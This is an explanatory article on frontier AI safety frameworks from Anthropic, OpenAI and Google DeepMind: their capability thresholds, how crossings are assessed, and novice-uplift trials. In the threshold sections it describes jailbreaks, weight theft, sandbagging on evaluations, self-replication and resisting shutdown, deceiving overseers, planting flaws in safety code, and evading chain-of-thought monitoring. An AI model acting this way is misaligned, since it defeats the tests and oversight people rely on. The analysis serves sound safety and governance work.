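# Responsible Scaling Policies and Preparedness Frameworks: What They Track and How They Differ from Binding Usage Prohibitions

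## Frontier models and the documents that govern their release

A frontier safety framework is a policy that an AI developer publishes about its own most capable models. It names abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and sets out the protections the developer will add, or the release it will hold back, if a model turns out to have them. The best-known examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. These policies differ from usage prohibitions, which are rules in statutes and customer contracts about what people may not do with AI. Usage prohibitions mostly bind people other than the developer and apply later, when someone uses a model.

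### What a frontier model is

Frontier models are general-purpose, so the same model can summarise a contract, write software and answer questions about virology. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a set of pledges by AI companies, defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". This definition is relative and specifies no size or test score, so an unchanged model can stop counting as frontier AI when better ones appear.

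*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a scientific review with contributions from more than 100 experts, describes how developers make a frontier model. In the first stage of training, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. When the model makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between its many simple processing units. These strengths are numbers called weights. In a second stage, the developer rewards the answers it wants and penalises the others. Once training ends, anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of US dollars.

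The developer of a frontier model chooses the data and the training method but does not program each ability, and so has to find out what the model has learned. Bengio and colleagues call some abilities emergent, meaning that they arise unexpectedly in training and are hard to predict even for someone who knows everything about the training setup. Abilities are also uneven. A model that can answer expert-level science questions may miscount the objects in a picture, so success or failure at one task is a poor guide to performance on the next.

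A model can also become more capable after its weights are final. With more computing time for each answer, or extra software that lets it plan and act on a computer, it can complete tasks that it failed before.

### Testing a model and protecting it

Developers therefore run evaluations, which are systematic assessments of what a model can do, where it is vulnerable or what effects it may have, before or after release. Some evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that produce a score. In others, known as red-teaming, people act as attackers and adapt their attempts to the model. In its first framework, OpenAI (2023) planned to evaluate models before, during and after training, and whenever the effective computing power behind a model had more than doubled.

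A raw score on a test of dangerous abilities means little, because much dangerous knowledge is already in libraries. A model that recites a microbiology textbook adds almost nothing for a person who owns the textbook. Researchers therefore measure uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than with the other tools available. They compare how people do on the same task with the model and without it, for example with an ordinary internet connection. OpenAI's first framework included this comparison, rating a model as low risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats if it was about as useful as textbooks and search engines.

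A test that finds no problem is limited evidence that a model is safe. Bengio and colleagues point out that the testers may only have lacked time or access. They also report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. This kind of uncertainty has already led companies to add safeguards without having to show that a model is dangerous. In 2025, several released new models with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help towards a biological weapon.

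A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from a model. The developer can filter the model's answers, restrict who has access, monitor use, guard the weights against theft, or train the model to refuse certain requests. Many of these measures are outside the model itself. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, including GPT-5, with a chat interface, web access and content processing. A filter on harmful answers is part of that system.

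Jailbreaks and theft of a model's weights can both defeat safeguards. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get past them, such as a forbidden request presented as a scene from a novel. Theft is worse, because a filter on the developer's servers has no effect on a copy running on the thief's. The same limit applies to every copy of a model whose weights the developer has published. In the second version of its framework, Anthropic (2024) therefore assumed that jailbreaks and stolen weights were both possible and committed to testing models without their safety training. A refusal in a test doesn't show whether the model could have helped, which is what the tester needs to know.

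### Four kinds of document

Developers publish several documents about their models, and readers who want to know what a company has promised need to pick the right one. Anthropic publishes all four of the main kinds:

| Document | Question for which a reader would consult it | Anthropic's version |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | At what level of dangerous ability will the developer add safeguards or hold a model back? | Responsible Scaling Policy |
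| Usage policy | What may customers not do with the model? | Usage Policy |
| System card | What did the developer find when it tested this particular model, and how did it protect it? | Claude Opus 4.6 System Card |
| Behaviour specification | How should the model itself behave? | Claude's constitution |

The documents depend on one another. Anthropic's framework sets a threshold for the automation of AI research, and the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports whether the model crossed it. In its February 2026 assessment, Anthropic determined that the model had not, but noted in the system card that this kind of conclusion was becoming harder to reach with confidence (Anthropic, 2026).

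A ban on certain uses can be one of the safeguards within a framework. In the 2024 version of its framework, Anthropic listed enforcement of its Usage Policy among the baseline protections for all its models, along with training against harmful answers and automated detection of misuse. Such a ban cannot replace the other safeguards, because terms of service are unlikely to stop someone intent on building a weapon.

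### How frameworks began

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, a web post of 26 September 2023, sets out the general idea. METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and it was called ARC Evals until December of that year. It defines a responsible scaling policy as one that specifies what level of ability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to keep deploying models or making them more capable until those protections improve. Such conditional promises are now called if-then commitments. Anthropic had put the first version of its own policy into effect on 19 September, but by then METR had already been consulting with several parties on the idea. METR credited the researcher Paul Christiano with much of the intellectual content.

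METR's main example of how the condition works is a language model that could walk a would-be terrorist through the laboratory protocols for building a dangerous pathogen. Someone with enough expertise in biology could probably build one today, and the scarcity of that expertise is part of what keeps people safe. The model's developer would therefore need to ensure, with very high reliability, that no user inside or outside the company could get this help, and to prevent theft of the weights. If it can't prevent such misuse, it should not deploy the model, even internally. If it can't prevent theft, it should secure the weights as well as it can and stop developing further models with such abilities until its security is adequate. With both protections in place, it could continue, and the same knowledge of biology is likely to be useful in medicine.

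According to METR, a good policy should specify limits and protections, how the developer will test for early warning signs, whether it is prepared to pause if it cannot improve protections quickly, and how outsiders can check that it keeps its commitments.

Part of the appeal was political. People who feared catastrophe and wanted a moratorium could accept a rule that halts development when dangerous abilities appear, and people who thought it too early to worry could accept it because development continues until then. The rule depends on tests accurate enough to show whether those abilities are present, and METR conceded that nobody could be sure of building them. METR also expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient, and did not intend the policies "as a substitute for regulation, now or in the future". It revised that passage a month after publication because readers had worried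 that it would seem to be offering such a substitute.

Anthropic organised its first policy around AI Safety Levels, sets of safeguards that grow stricter as models grow more capable. It defined the early levels in detail and left the later ones largely undefined until it better understood the models they would cover. In a post on the policy's third version, Anthropic (2026) explained that it had hoped to start a "race to the top" in which competitors would adopt similar policies, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so "within a few months".

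OpenAI published a beta version of its Preparedness Framework on 18 December 2023. The framework graded models from low to critical in four areas of risk. OpenAI promised to release only models that scored medium or below with safeguards in place, and to continue developing only those that scored high or below. Google DeepMind's framework came in May 2024, eight months after Anthropic's. It is hard to say how far Anthropic's example prompted either framework. OpenAI credited other organisations for publishing responsible scaling policies, but it also presented its framework as a way to meet voluntary commitments it had made in July 2023, before Anthropic's policy existed.

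### The Seoul commitments and the spread of frameworks

Governments then took up the idea. On 21 May 2024, at the opening of the AI Seoul Summit, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government emphasized the geographical spread of the signatories, which included Zhipu.ai from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates alongside Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and others. Only three of the sixteen (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) had already released detailed policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024).

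Each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The company was to set thresholds at which these risks would be intolerable unless reduced, explain how it would keep risks below them, and state what it would do if a model reached them. The signatories promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard could reduce the risk enough. They also promised to be publicly transparent about all this, except where the information would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial details to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit.

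The commitments are voluntary, and the text gives no government a means of enforcing them. But they did set a deadline, and the number of frameworks grew around it. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, published in November 2025, counted at least twelve companies that had published or announced a framework, over half of them in 2025. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) also counts twelve. This agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because Malcolm Murray also led a chapter of the safety report's 2026 edition, which also gives a figure of twelve, but for companies that published or updated a framework during 2025.

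Twelve is also fewer than the sixteen companies that signed in Seoul. Part of the gap depends on what counts as a framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) refers in a footnote to similar documents from IBM and Samsung, both signatories.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which compares companies' safety practices, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union approached. The institute nonetheless found that the frameworks have "weak teeth", because some lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

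In all of these documents, the developer makes promises about its own conduct, such as not releasing a model that could help make a weapon until the safeguards work. The developer can break such a promise before any customer uses the model. A usage prohibition, such as a ban on using the model to make a weapon, applies to users and presumes that they already have the model.

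## The capability threshold: what the frameworks track

The promises in a framework depend on conditions, such as a model becoming able to help someone make a weapon. Developers state each condition as a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the framework calls for more safeguards or more scrutiny. An exact threshold specifies a danger, an actor who could cause it, and how much the model would help that actor. To turn a topic such as biology into a threshold, a developer specifies which weapons it has in mind, who might build them, and how much closer the model would bring those people to success.

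### One threshold taken apart

The first threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers AI systems that can significantly help individuals or groups with a basic technical background to create or obtain, and to deploy, chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. Anthropic's example of a basic background is an undergraduate degree in a scientific or technical subject.

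The danger is the use of a weapon capable of catastrophe. The actor is someone with about as much training as a science graduate, alone or in a group, and the degree of help is whatever "significantly" covers. A worrying model can still fall below the threshold if it fails to meet any one of these conditions. A model that speeds up an experienced virologist's work but doesn't help the graduate fails the condition on the actor. One that teaches the graduate to poison a single victim fails the condition on the danger, and one that teaches the graduate only what a library could fails the condition on the degree of help.

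This threshold is most specific about the actor and least specific about the degree of help, since Anthropic does not put a number on "significantly". Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. It instead recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety, but acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

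OpenAI's equivalent threshold has the same gap. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique of the 2025 version, points out that the wording could describe a model that enables 0.01% of novices to create a weapon or one that enables all of them. If 100,000 novices tried, ten would succeed with the first model and all 100,000 with the second. A developer using the lower figure would need to act much earlier.

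The degree of help also needs a baseline. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) compares a model's help with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. If the baseline instead moved with the tools available, a series of small steps could take the whole industry past the danger point without any single model appearing to cross it. For example, a new model that helps novices no more than an existing free chatbot adds nothing to what is on the internet today, but it still counts when compared with 2021. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses a similar fixed baseline, a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

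Some thresholds cover actions the model could take by itself, such as carrying out a cyberattack without human guidance. These thresholds depend on how much the model can do alone, and sometimes on how much access its developer has given it.

### How a danger gets onto the list

A developer could write thresholds for any number of dangers, so it needs some way to choose. OpenAI gives a capability the closest attention, as what it calls a Tracked Category, if the risk meets five criteria:

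1. Plausible: there is a causal path by which the capability, as frontier AI provides it, could lead to severe harm.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt evaluations that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: the harm could plausibly kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.
4. Net new: without frontier AI, nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of actor, using tools such as those of 2021.
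5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people suffer the harm at once, or no feasible measure could prevent it once the outcome has occurred.

Help with a biological weapon meets all five criteria. Ordinary email fraud is plausible and measurable, but it isn't new, because criminals committed it well before frontier AI. A gradual decline in students' ability to write might be new and widespread, but it fails the fifth criterion because schools would have years to respond.

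Unlike the others, the second criterion concerns the state of testing. A danger that nobody knows how to measure fails it, however grave. This has a practical reason, since a threshold would never trigger anything if no test could detect that it had been crossed. But it also means that a category's absence is poor evidence that OpenAI considers the risk small.

OpenAI deals with part of this problem through Research Categories, which are areas where it wants better threat models and tests before it sets thresholds. It lists five:

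| Research category | What the model could do |
|---|---|
| Long-range autonomy | Carry out a long series of actions, enough to realise a threat such as a cyberattack, without human direction |
| Sandbagging | Perform differently in evaluations than in real conditions, which makes the results unreliable |
| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Survive, copy itself, resist shutdown, acquire resources and commit crimes that together cause severe harm |
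| Undermining safeguards | Act against the protections on it, for instance by deceiving its overseers or planting flaws in safety code |
| Nuclear and radiological | Help create a radiological threat, or speed up the development of a nuclear one without detection |

Sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during a test, matters even though it doesn't meet the criteria. It doesn't directly kill anyone, but every other threshold depends on test results, so a model that sandbags could cross a biological threshold without anyone noticing.

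The boundary between the two lists can move. OpenAI's first framework had a single category called Model Autonomy. Version 2 dropped persuasion and split Model Autonomy into three categories. OpenAI now tracks self-improvement and treats long-range autonomy and autonomous replication as research categories. It argued that self-improvement poses a distinct risk, because a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities could be hard to follow and impossible to undo, and that it is tested differently from the other two. OpenAI plans to track autonomous replication too if the threat from it becomes clearer.

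Anthropic requires each of its periodic Risk Reports to document the criteria it used to choose which catastrophic risks to assess. It also sets a higher bar for harm than OpenAI does, generally using "catastrophic risk" to mean the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or a fundamental destabilisation of global systems. An attack that did $300 billion of damage to one country's economy would be severe by OpenAI's definition but might not be catastrophic by Anthropic's.

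### The versions in use

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 8 July 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article of 12 November, still quoted its definitions. Another revision may follow. Anthropic is considering an update to preserve human control over the development of frontier models, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

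Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from 15 April 2025. On 18 August 2026, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a rewrite was under way. That day OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which described two recent signs of growing risk: an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, and early evidence that OpenAI's upcoming model Astra might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. Version 2 was still in use two weeks later, when OpenAI applied its Critical level to Astra in *Path to Astra*. By 18 November OpenAI had introduced safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe, as it explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A safety case changes how a developer shows that it has a danger under control, but the thresholds can stay the same.

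Google DeepMind published version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. Its thresholds are called critical capability levels. A model that reaches one may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the developer takes measures to reduce it.

### What each company tracks

The three frameworks overlap most on biological and chemical weapons and on automated AI research.

| Danger | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, version 3.0 |
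|---|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Threshold for non-novel weapons | High level | One level for all chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Separate threshold | Critical level | No separate level |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | No row of their own | Research category | Same level as chemical and biological weapons |
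| Cyberattack | No row | High and Critical levels | One level |
| Automated AI research | One threshold, which Anthropic can meet in two ways | High and Critical levels | One level for acceleration, one for automation |
| Misalignment | Threshold based on abilities and use | No tracked category; related research categories | Two exploratory levels |
| Harmful manipulation | No row | No tracked category | One level |

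OpenAI defines its two levels, High and Critical, in general terms that apply in every category. At the High level, a model significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes. At the Critical level, it creates a meaningful risk of a qualitatively new route to severe harm with no ready precedent. The levels therefore differ partly in kind, since ten times as many attacks of a familiar type would be a High-level danger and a new type of attack would be a Critical one.

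A gap in the table can also depend on which of a company's documents is used. Since May 2026 OpenAI has had a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to address its legal duties in California and the European Union. Its risk areas include harmful manipulation and loss of control, as well as cyber offence and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI still treats the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, and warns that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently.

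### Biological and chemical weapons

OpenAI's High level covers a model that enables novices to create known biological or chemical threats by giving them meaningful help beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. This is close to Anthropic's threshold for non-novel weapons, but Anthropic's wording also includes deploying the threat. A model that could guide a graduate through production but couldn't help with dispersal would therefore reach OpenAI's High level but, on a literal reading, not Anthropic's threshold.

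Anthropic's second weapons threshold concerns novel weapons with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. The actor is a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading international programmes. The team lacks a specialist, one of the few hundred or so people in the world who could take such a weapon from design through testing and formulation to dissemination. A model crosses the threshold if it can stand in for that specialist. A separate threshold makes sense because this team needs rare expertise, whereas a graduate who wants to copy a known weapon needs competent instruction, which many people could give.

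Anthropic has changed its position on moderately resourced state programmes. In March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could substantially help them. In May 2026 it revised the threshold for novel weapons to "better track the threat model of concern".

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it meets either of two criteria. The first is that it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to a new agent in the top category of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which covers agents with high mortality and easy transmission. The second is that it can complete the whole engineering or synthesis cycle of a new or already regulated biological threat without human intervention once it is connected to laboratory equipment.

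These differences affect which models meet each threshold. A model that can replace a world-leading weapons specialist, but only for a team with a large budget and several biologists, closely fits Anthropic's description. It might also reach OpenAI's Critical level, depending on whether one of those biologists is an "expert", a term the threshold doesn't define. A model that helps a lone expert with little money design a new pathogen fits OpenAI's wording better, because Anthropic's threshold assumes a team with resources.

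Google DeepMind defined its level for these weapons by expected harm, which combines how bad an outcome would be with how likely it is. A model reaches the level if it gives actors with low to medium resources enough uplift, in reference scenarios, to produce additional expected harm on a severe scale. If a model gave a thousand groups a one-in-a-thousand chance each of causing a disaster, the expected number of disasters would be one, even though any particular group would almost certainly fail. This definition partly answers the complaint about percentages of novices, but it requires the developer to estimate how many people would try, which no test of the model can show.

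### Cyberattack

A model reaches OpenAI's High level for cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. OpenAI says a model could do this by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in real operations. The definition doesn't specify an attacker. The danger is that automation would let criminals and governments run more attacks than the need for skilled labour has allowed, which OpenAI worries could upset the balance between attack and defence.

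*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises this definition as vague and objects to its reliance on automation, since AI may greatly strengthen human attackers long before it replaces them. Ten people might use a model to do the work of a thousand while still approving every step. The objection is fair as a warning, but OpenAI introduces automation with the word "including", so it can choose whether to count other ways of removing a bottleneck.

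A model can again reach the Critical level in either of two ways. The first is if, with suitable tools, it can find and develop working zero-day exploits of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention. A zero-day exploit is an attack on a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. The second is if it can devise and carry out a new attack strategy against well-defended targets, given only a general goal. The critique called this level "extremely high" in discussing version 2, but OpenAI has since placed a model, Astra, there.

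OpenAI also tracks these abilities because a model that could break out of its closed test environment, or disable the systems that monitor it, could undermine OpenAI's ability to track all other risks. OpenAI links this danger to long-range autonomy because the model would have to act for some time without instructions.

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework has one capability level for cyberattacks. A model reaches it when it gives attackers enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale.

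Anthropic's table has no row for cyberattack. A Claude model that could break into well-defended systems would therefore not cross a threshold by that ability alone, so the lack of a reported crossing would not be evidence that the model is weak at hacking. Anthropic can still assess the danger in its Risk Reports, which must cover the threats in the table but can include others. It also notes that its Usage Policy deals with concerns beyond catastrophic risk. Hacking skill could also be relevant to the threshold for misaligned systems if it made sabotage easier. But Anthropic has not committed to treating any specific level of cyber ability as significant.

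### Automated AI research

A model that speeds up AI research could make every other danger arrive sooner. Anthropic's threshold covers systems that can fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security or rapidly upset the global balance of power. These fields include energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. For now, Anthropic evaluates models only on AI research, where it expects them to be strongest and finds progress easier to assess.

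Anthropic will consider the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. It will also consider the threshold met if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably relate to the automation of AI research. It defines this acceleration as "double the rate of progress" in overall AI capabilities.

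Suppose that in a normal year the computing power behind the leading models grows 3-fold, and better algorithms make each unit of it 3 times as productive. The effective scale then grows 9-fold. Doubling the rate of progress means making two normal years' progress in one, which gives an 81-fold scale-up (9 × 9) rather than an 18-fold one, because the gains compound. Equivalently, the 9-fold gain that used to take twelve months now takes six.

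Anthropic adds that this is different from doubling researchers' productivity, because doubling the inputs to research doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress. To extend its example, the gap can be large if AI helps only with algorithms while the supply of computing power grows at its usual pace because factories and power stations take as long to build as before.

| Speed of algorithmic progress | Growth in computing power | Algorithmic gain | Effective scale-up in one year | Overall rate of progress |
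|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3-fold | 3-fold | 9-fold | 1 × normal |
| Doubled | 3-fold | 9-fold | 27-fold | 1.5 × normal |
| Tripled | 3-fold | 27-fold | 81-fold | 2 × normal |

Under these assumptions, algorithmic progress has to triple before the overall rate doubles. Researchers might need to become more than three times as productive to triple it, since they would spend some of the time they saved waiting for experiments to run on the same limited stock of chips. A company could truthfully report that AI had doubled its engineers' output and still be well short of the threshold.

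The doubling must hold against both the rate that Anthropic would expect without significant contributions from AI and the fastest rate it has observed without such contributions over an extended period, which means at least three generations of models. Anthropic revised the threshold in version 3.4 partly to settle a case in which progress doubles against the first baseline but not the second. In a hypothetical example, progress has long run at 9-fold a year, but other sources of progress are declining, and the rate without AI tools would now be only 3-fold. If AI keeps the rate at 9-fold, progress is twice as fast as it would otherwise be, because two years at 3-fold also give 9-fold. But it is no faster than before, so the threshold is not met. Anthropic reasons that in such a case the gains from AI might continue only to offset the slowdown elsewhere.

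The threshold has two further conditions. The doubling must plausibly be due largely to automated research or engineering, rather than to more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity. Continuing the trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. The threshold is meant to capture the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build even better ones.

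The doubling can be one that Anthropic observes or one that it expects. Zinner explains that the word "expect" matters because, by the time benchmark results show faster progress, the research behind them has already taken place. A company that waited for those results might make its safety decisions too late. But a forecast gives outsiders less to check, since it depends on assumptions that the company may keep confidential. Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

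OpenAI sets two thresholds for self-improvement. A model reaches the lower one, High, if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a highly capable assistant with the skills of a mid-career research engineer, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. This threshold serves as a warning, and OpenAI wants to have made significant progress on safety research and security by the time a model reaches it. Anthropic's table has no equivalent, although Anthropic suggests that adding earlier thresholds that are easier to measure may be sensible.

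OpenAI's Critical level means fully automated AI research. Its leading indicator is a superhuman research agent. Its lagging indicator is a model that causes a generation's worth of improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 (for example, in four weeks), and keeps up that pace for several months. On the numbers in Anthropic's example, five years' progress in one year would be a 59,049-fold (9⁵) scale-up, compared with 81-fold (9²) for Anthropic's condition of doubled progress. The comparison is rough because the two companies use different baselines and measure different things, but it suggests that Anthropic's condition would be met well before OpenAI's lagging indicator.

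Google DeepMind separated acceleration from automation in version 3.0 of its framework. The acceleration level applies when developers have used a model to speed up AI development and progress has become substantially faster than historical rates. The automation level applies when a model can fully automate the work of any team at Google focused on improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost. Google DeepMind did not specify how much faster counts as "substantially", so its acceleration level is more flexible than Anthropic's doubling threshold and harder for outsiders to check.

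This threshold has been hard to define. Anthropic introduced it in October 2024, split it into two levels in March 2025, and reinterpreted it in April 2026 and again that July, when it acknowledged that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes since the previous report. Repeated revision can mean that a company is learning what it needs to measure, but it also makes assessments hard to compare from year to year and allows a company to change a threshold as its models approach it.

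### Misalignment

A model is misaligned when it pursues aims that its developer and users did not intend. Anthropic's misalignment threshold covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate capacity for autonomous goal-directed action and subterfuge. These conditions together must make it plausible that the systems could, deliberately or inadvertently, carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe.

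The threat here comes from the model itself. In the near term, Anthropic is mostly concerned about models used inside major AI companies, where they could manipulate how developers train and deploy later models, or distort the evidence people use to judge whether those models are safe. The concern may later extend to models used in government and other high-stakes settings. A model could carry out this kind of sabotage without a weapon, because the harm could come years later through a successor model.

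Anthropic heads this column of its table "Capability or usage threshold", and this row shows why the heading includes usage. The same weights could be below the threshold as a chatbot that answers tax questions and above it as an agent that writes most of a company's training code. Because the developer chooses how much to rely on a model and what access to give it, the developer could cross the threshold without training a new model, by giving an existing one more responsibility.

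OpenAI's framework spreads the abilities that a misaligned model would need across its research categories, including long-range autonomy, sandbagging and undermining safeguards. These categories have no High or Critical levels. They matter more when a model also reaches High or Critical in a tracked category. OpenAI then plans to respond to long-range autonomy by requiring a report on safeguards against misalignment. The critique of version 2 calls this arrangement confusing and notes that OpenAI does not make clear whether or when it will measure these abilities.

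Google DeepMind took a third approach, with two exploratory levels for what it calls instrumental reasoning. A model reaches the first when it understands its own situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that, without additional precautions, Google DeepMind could not rule out the model significantly undermining human control. It reaches the second when this remains true even if overseers monitor its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before answering. These levels depend much more on what the model can do than on the job it is given. A model with the required stealth would reach them before anyone gave it access to sensitive systems, whereas Anthropic's wording makes that access part of the threshold.

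## Crossing a threshold: what counts as evidence

A developer can't directly test whether its model would help a science graduate build a weapon, because the test would be a crime. Instead, it tests something safer and infers from the result whether the model poses the danger that the threshold describes. This inference takes several steps, and each can make the model look more or less dangerous than it is.

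### From a test result to a finding

The easiest evidence to gather comes from proxy tasks, which are harmless exercises that need some of the same skills as the dangerous work. For a weapons threshold, a tester might ask the model to explain in writing why a culture of an ordinary virus has died. If the model answers as well as a trained virologist, it can diagnose a fault from a clear description. But the threshold concerns a novice in a laboratory, who would have to notice the fault, describe it properly, understand the answer and carry it out by hand, and then do the same at every later stage. A novice with an 80% chance of getting through each of ten independent stages would finish all ten only about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰).

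Red-teaming by experts closes more of this gap. A specialist can question the model for days, notice when a confident answer would ruin the experiment, and judge how much the advice would have helped someone with less training. However, specialists ask better questions than novices do and may find it hard to imagine not knowing what they know, so their judgment of uplift is still an informed opinion.

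Randomised trials, which assign people at random to work with or without the model, measure uplift directly. They are slow and expensive, and they still use a harmless substitute for the real task. If few people in either group succeed, the result is also imprecise.

All of these methods depend on elicitation, which means getting the model's best performance out of it. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques such as best-of-N, in which the model makes several attempts and the tester keeps the best one. Anthropic believed it was unlikely to have substantially underestimated its models, but an attacker who needs only one working protocol can also make repeated attempts.

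Anthropic originally planned to leave a sixfold buffer in scale between its current models and a threshold, so that a test would give warning before a larger model became dangerous. It dropped the figure in 2024, explaining in its changelog that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict how large a buffer it needed.

Tests also become too easy. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The Decoder reported that in 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to score above 16 hours, a range in which METR has too few tasks for a stable measurement. METR could still have recognised a much more capable model, but it could not give a precise figure for this one. A near-perfect score therefore sets only a lower limit on what a model can do.

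Even a good test differs from an attack. A real attacker has to obtain materials, avoid the police and often get past defenders who react, so a passing score may overstate how useful the model is to criminals. But the attacker may have months to work, several accomplices and software that did not exist when the developer ran the test, so a failed test can understate the danger.

### Crossed, not crossed, and cannot rule out

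A developer can reach one of three findings from such evidence. The evidence may show that the model has the ability and so has crossed the threshold, or that it falls clearly short. If the evidence shows neither, the developer cannot rule out a crossing. This third finding reflects the limits of the evidence more than the model's abilities, so even a harmless model can receive it.

A model in the uncertain group is released with ordinary protections if the framework requires proof of danger, but gets the stronger ones if it requires proof of safety. Anthropic moved to proof of safety in October 2024, when it stopped relying on evaluations specified in advance and began to require an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold. It argued that fixed tests could miss new risks or be stricter than the threshold, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for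 its board to approve each one beforehand.

The new rule had its first major effect in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 protections, a stricter set of safeguards against weapons misuse and theft of the model's weights. Anthropic had not determined that the model had crossed the weapons threshold, but it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models, so it activated the protections as a precaution.

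Other developers reached similar positions that year, partly because dangerous capabilities become harder to rule out as models improve. A model that can't answer basic questions about laboratory work is obviously of little use to a terrorist. Once models answer those questions well, only slower and more expensive tests can show that they fall short of the threshold, and a developer may have its next model ready before the results arrive. Leaving out a necessary filter could also contribute to mass death, which is far worse than frustrating users with an unnecessary one.

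In a reply reprinted in the newsletter thezvi, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the company's strong biological safeguards but acknowledged that a filter that misses very little also blocks a significant number of legitimate requests. He also acknowledged that biologists joke about how restrictive Anthropic's filters are and that competitors advertise their own models as more permissive.

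A finding of "cannot rule out" also doesn't show how likely it is that a model has crossed a threshold. The same finding applies whether the chance is 5% or 90%. Once the safeguards are in place, the developer has less reason to find out which it is, and the public can't tell from the finding whether the danger has grown.

### Biological weapons

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) is a rare measurement of what novices can do in a physical laboratory. In this randomised trial, 153 novices worked either with AI models or with the internet alone on tasks that together represent the core steps of making a virus from genetic material. Of the novices with AI models, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of those without.

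These percentages represent four of 77 people and five of 76, a difference of one person. On those counts, a 95% confidence interval for the models' effect runs from about 10 percentage points worse to about 7 points better. The trial was too small to rule out a 7-point improvement, which would have doubled the success rate. Hong and colleagues also pooled the individual tasks and estimated that participants were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task with the models, with a 95% interval from 0.74 (a moderate hindrance) to 2.62 (a large benefit).

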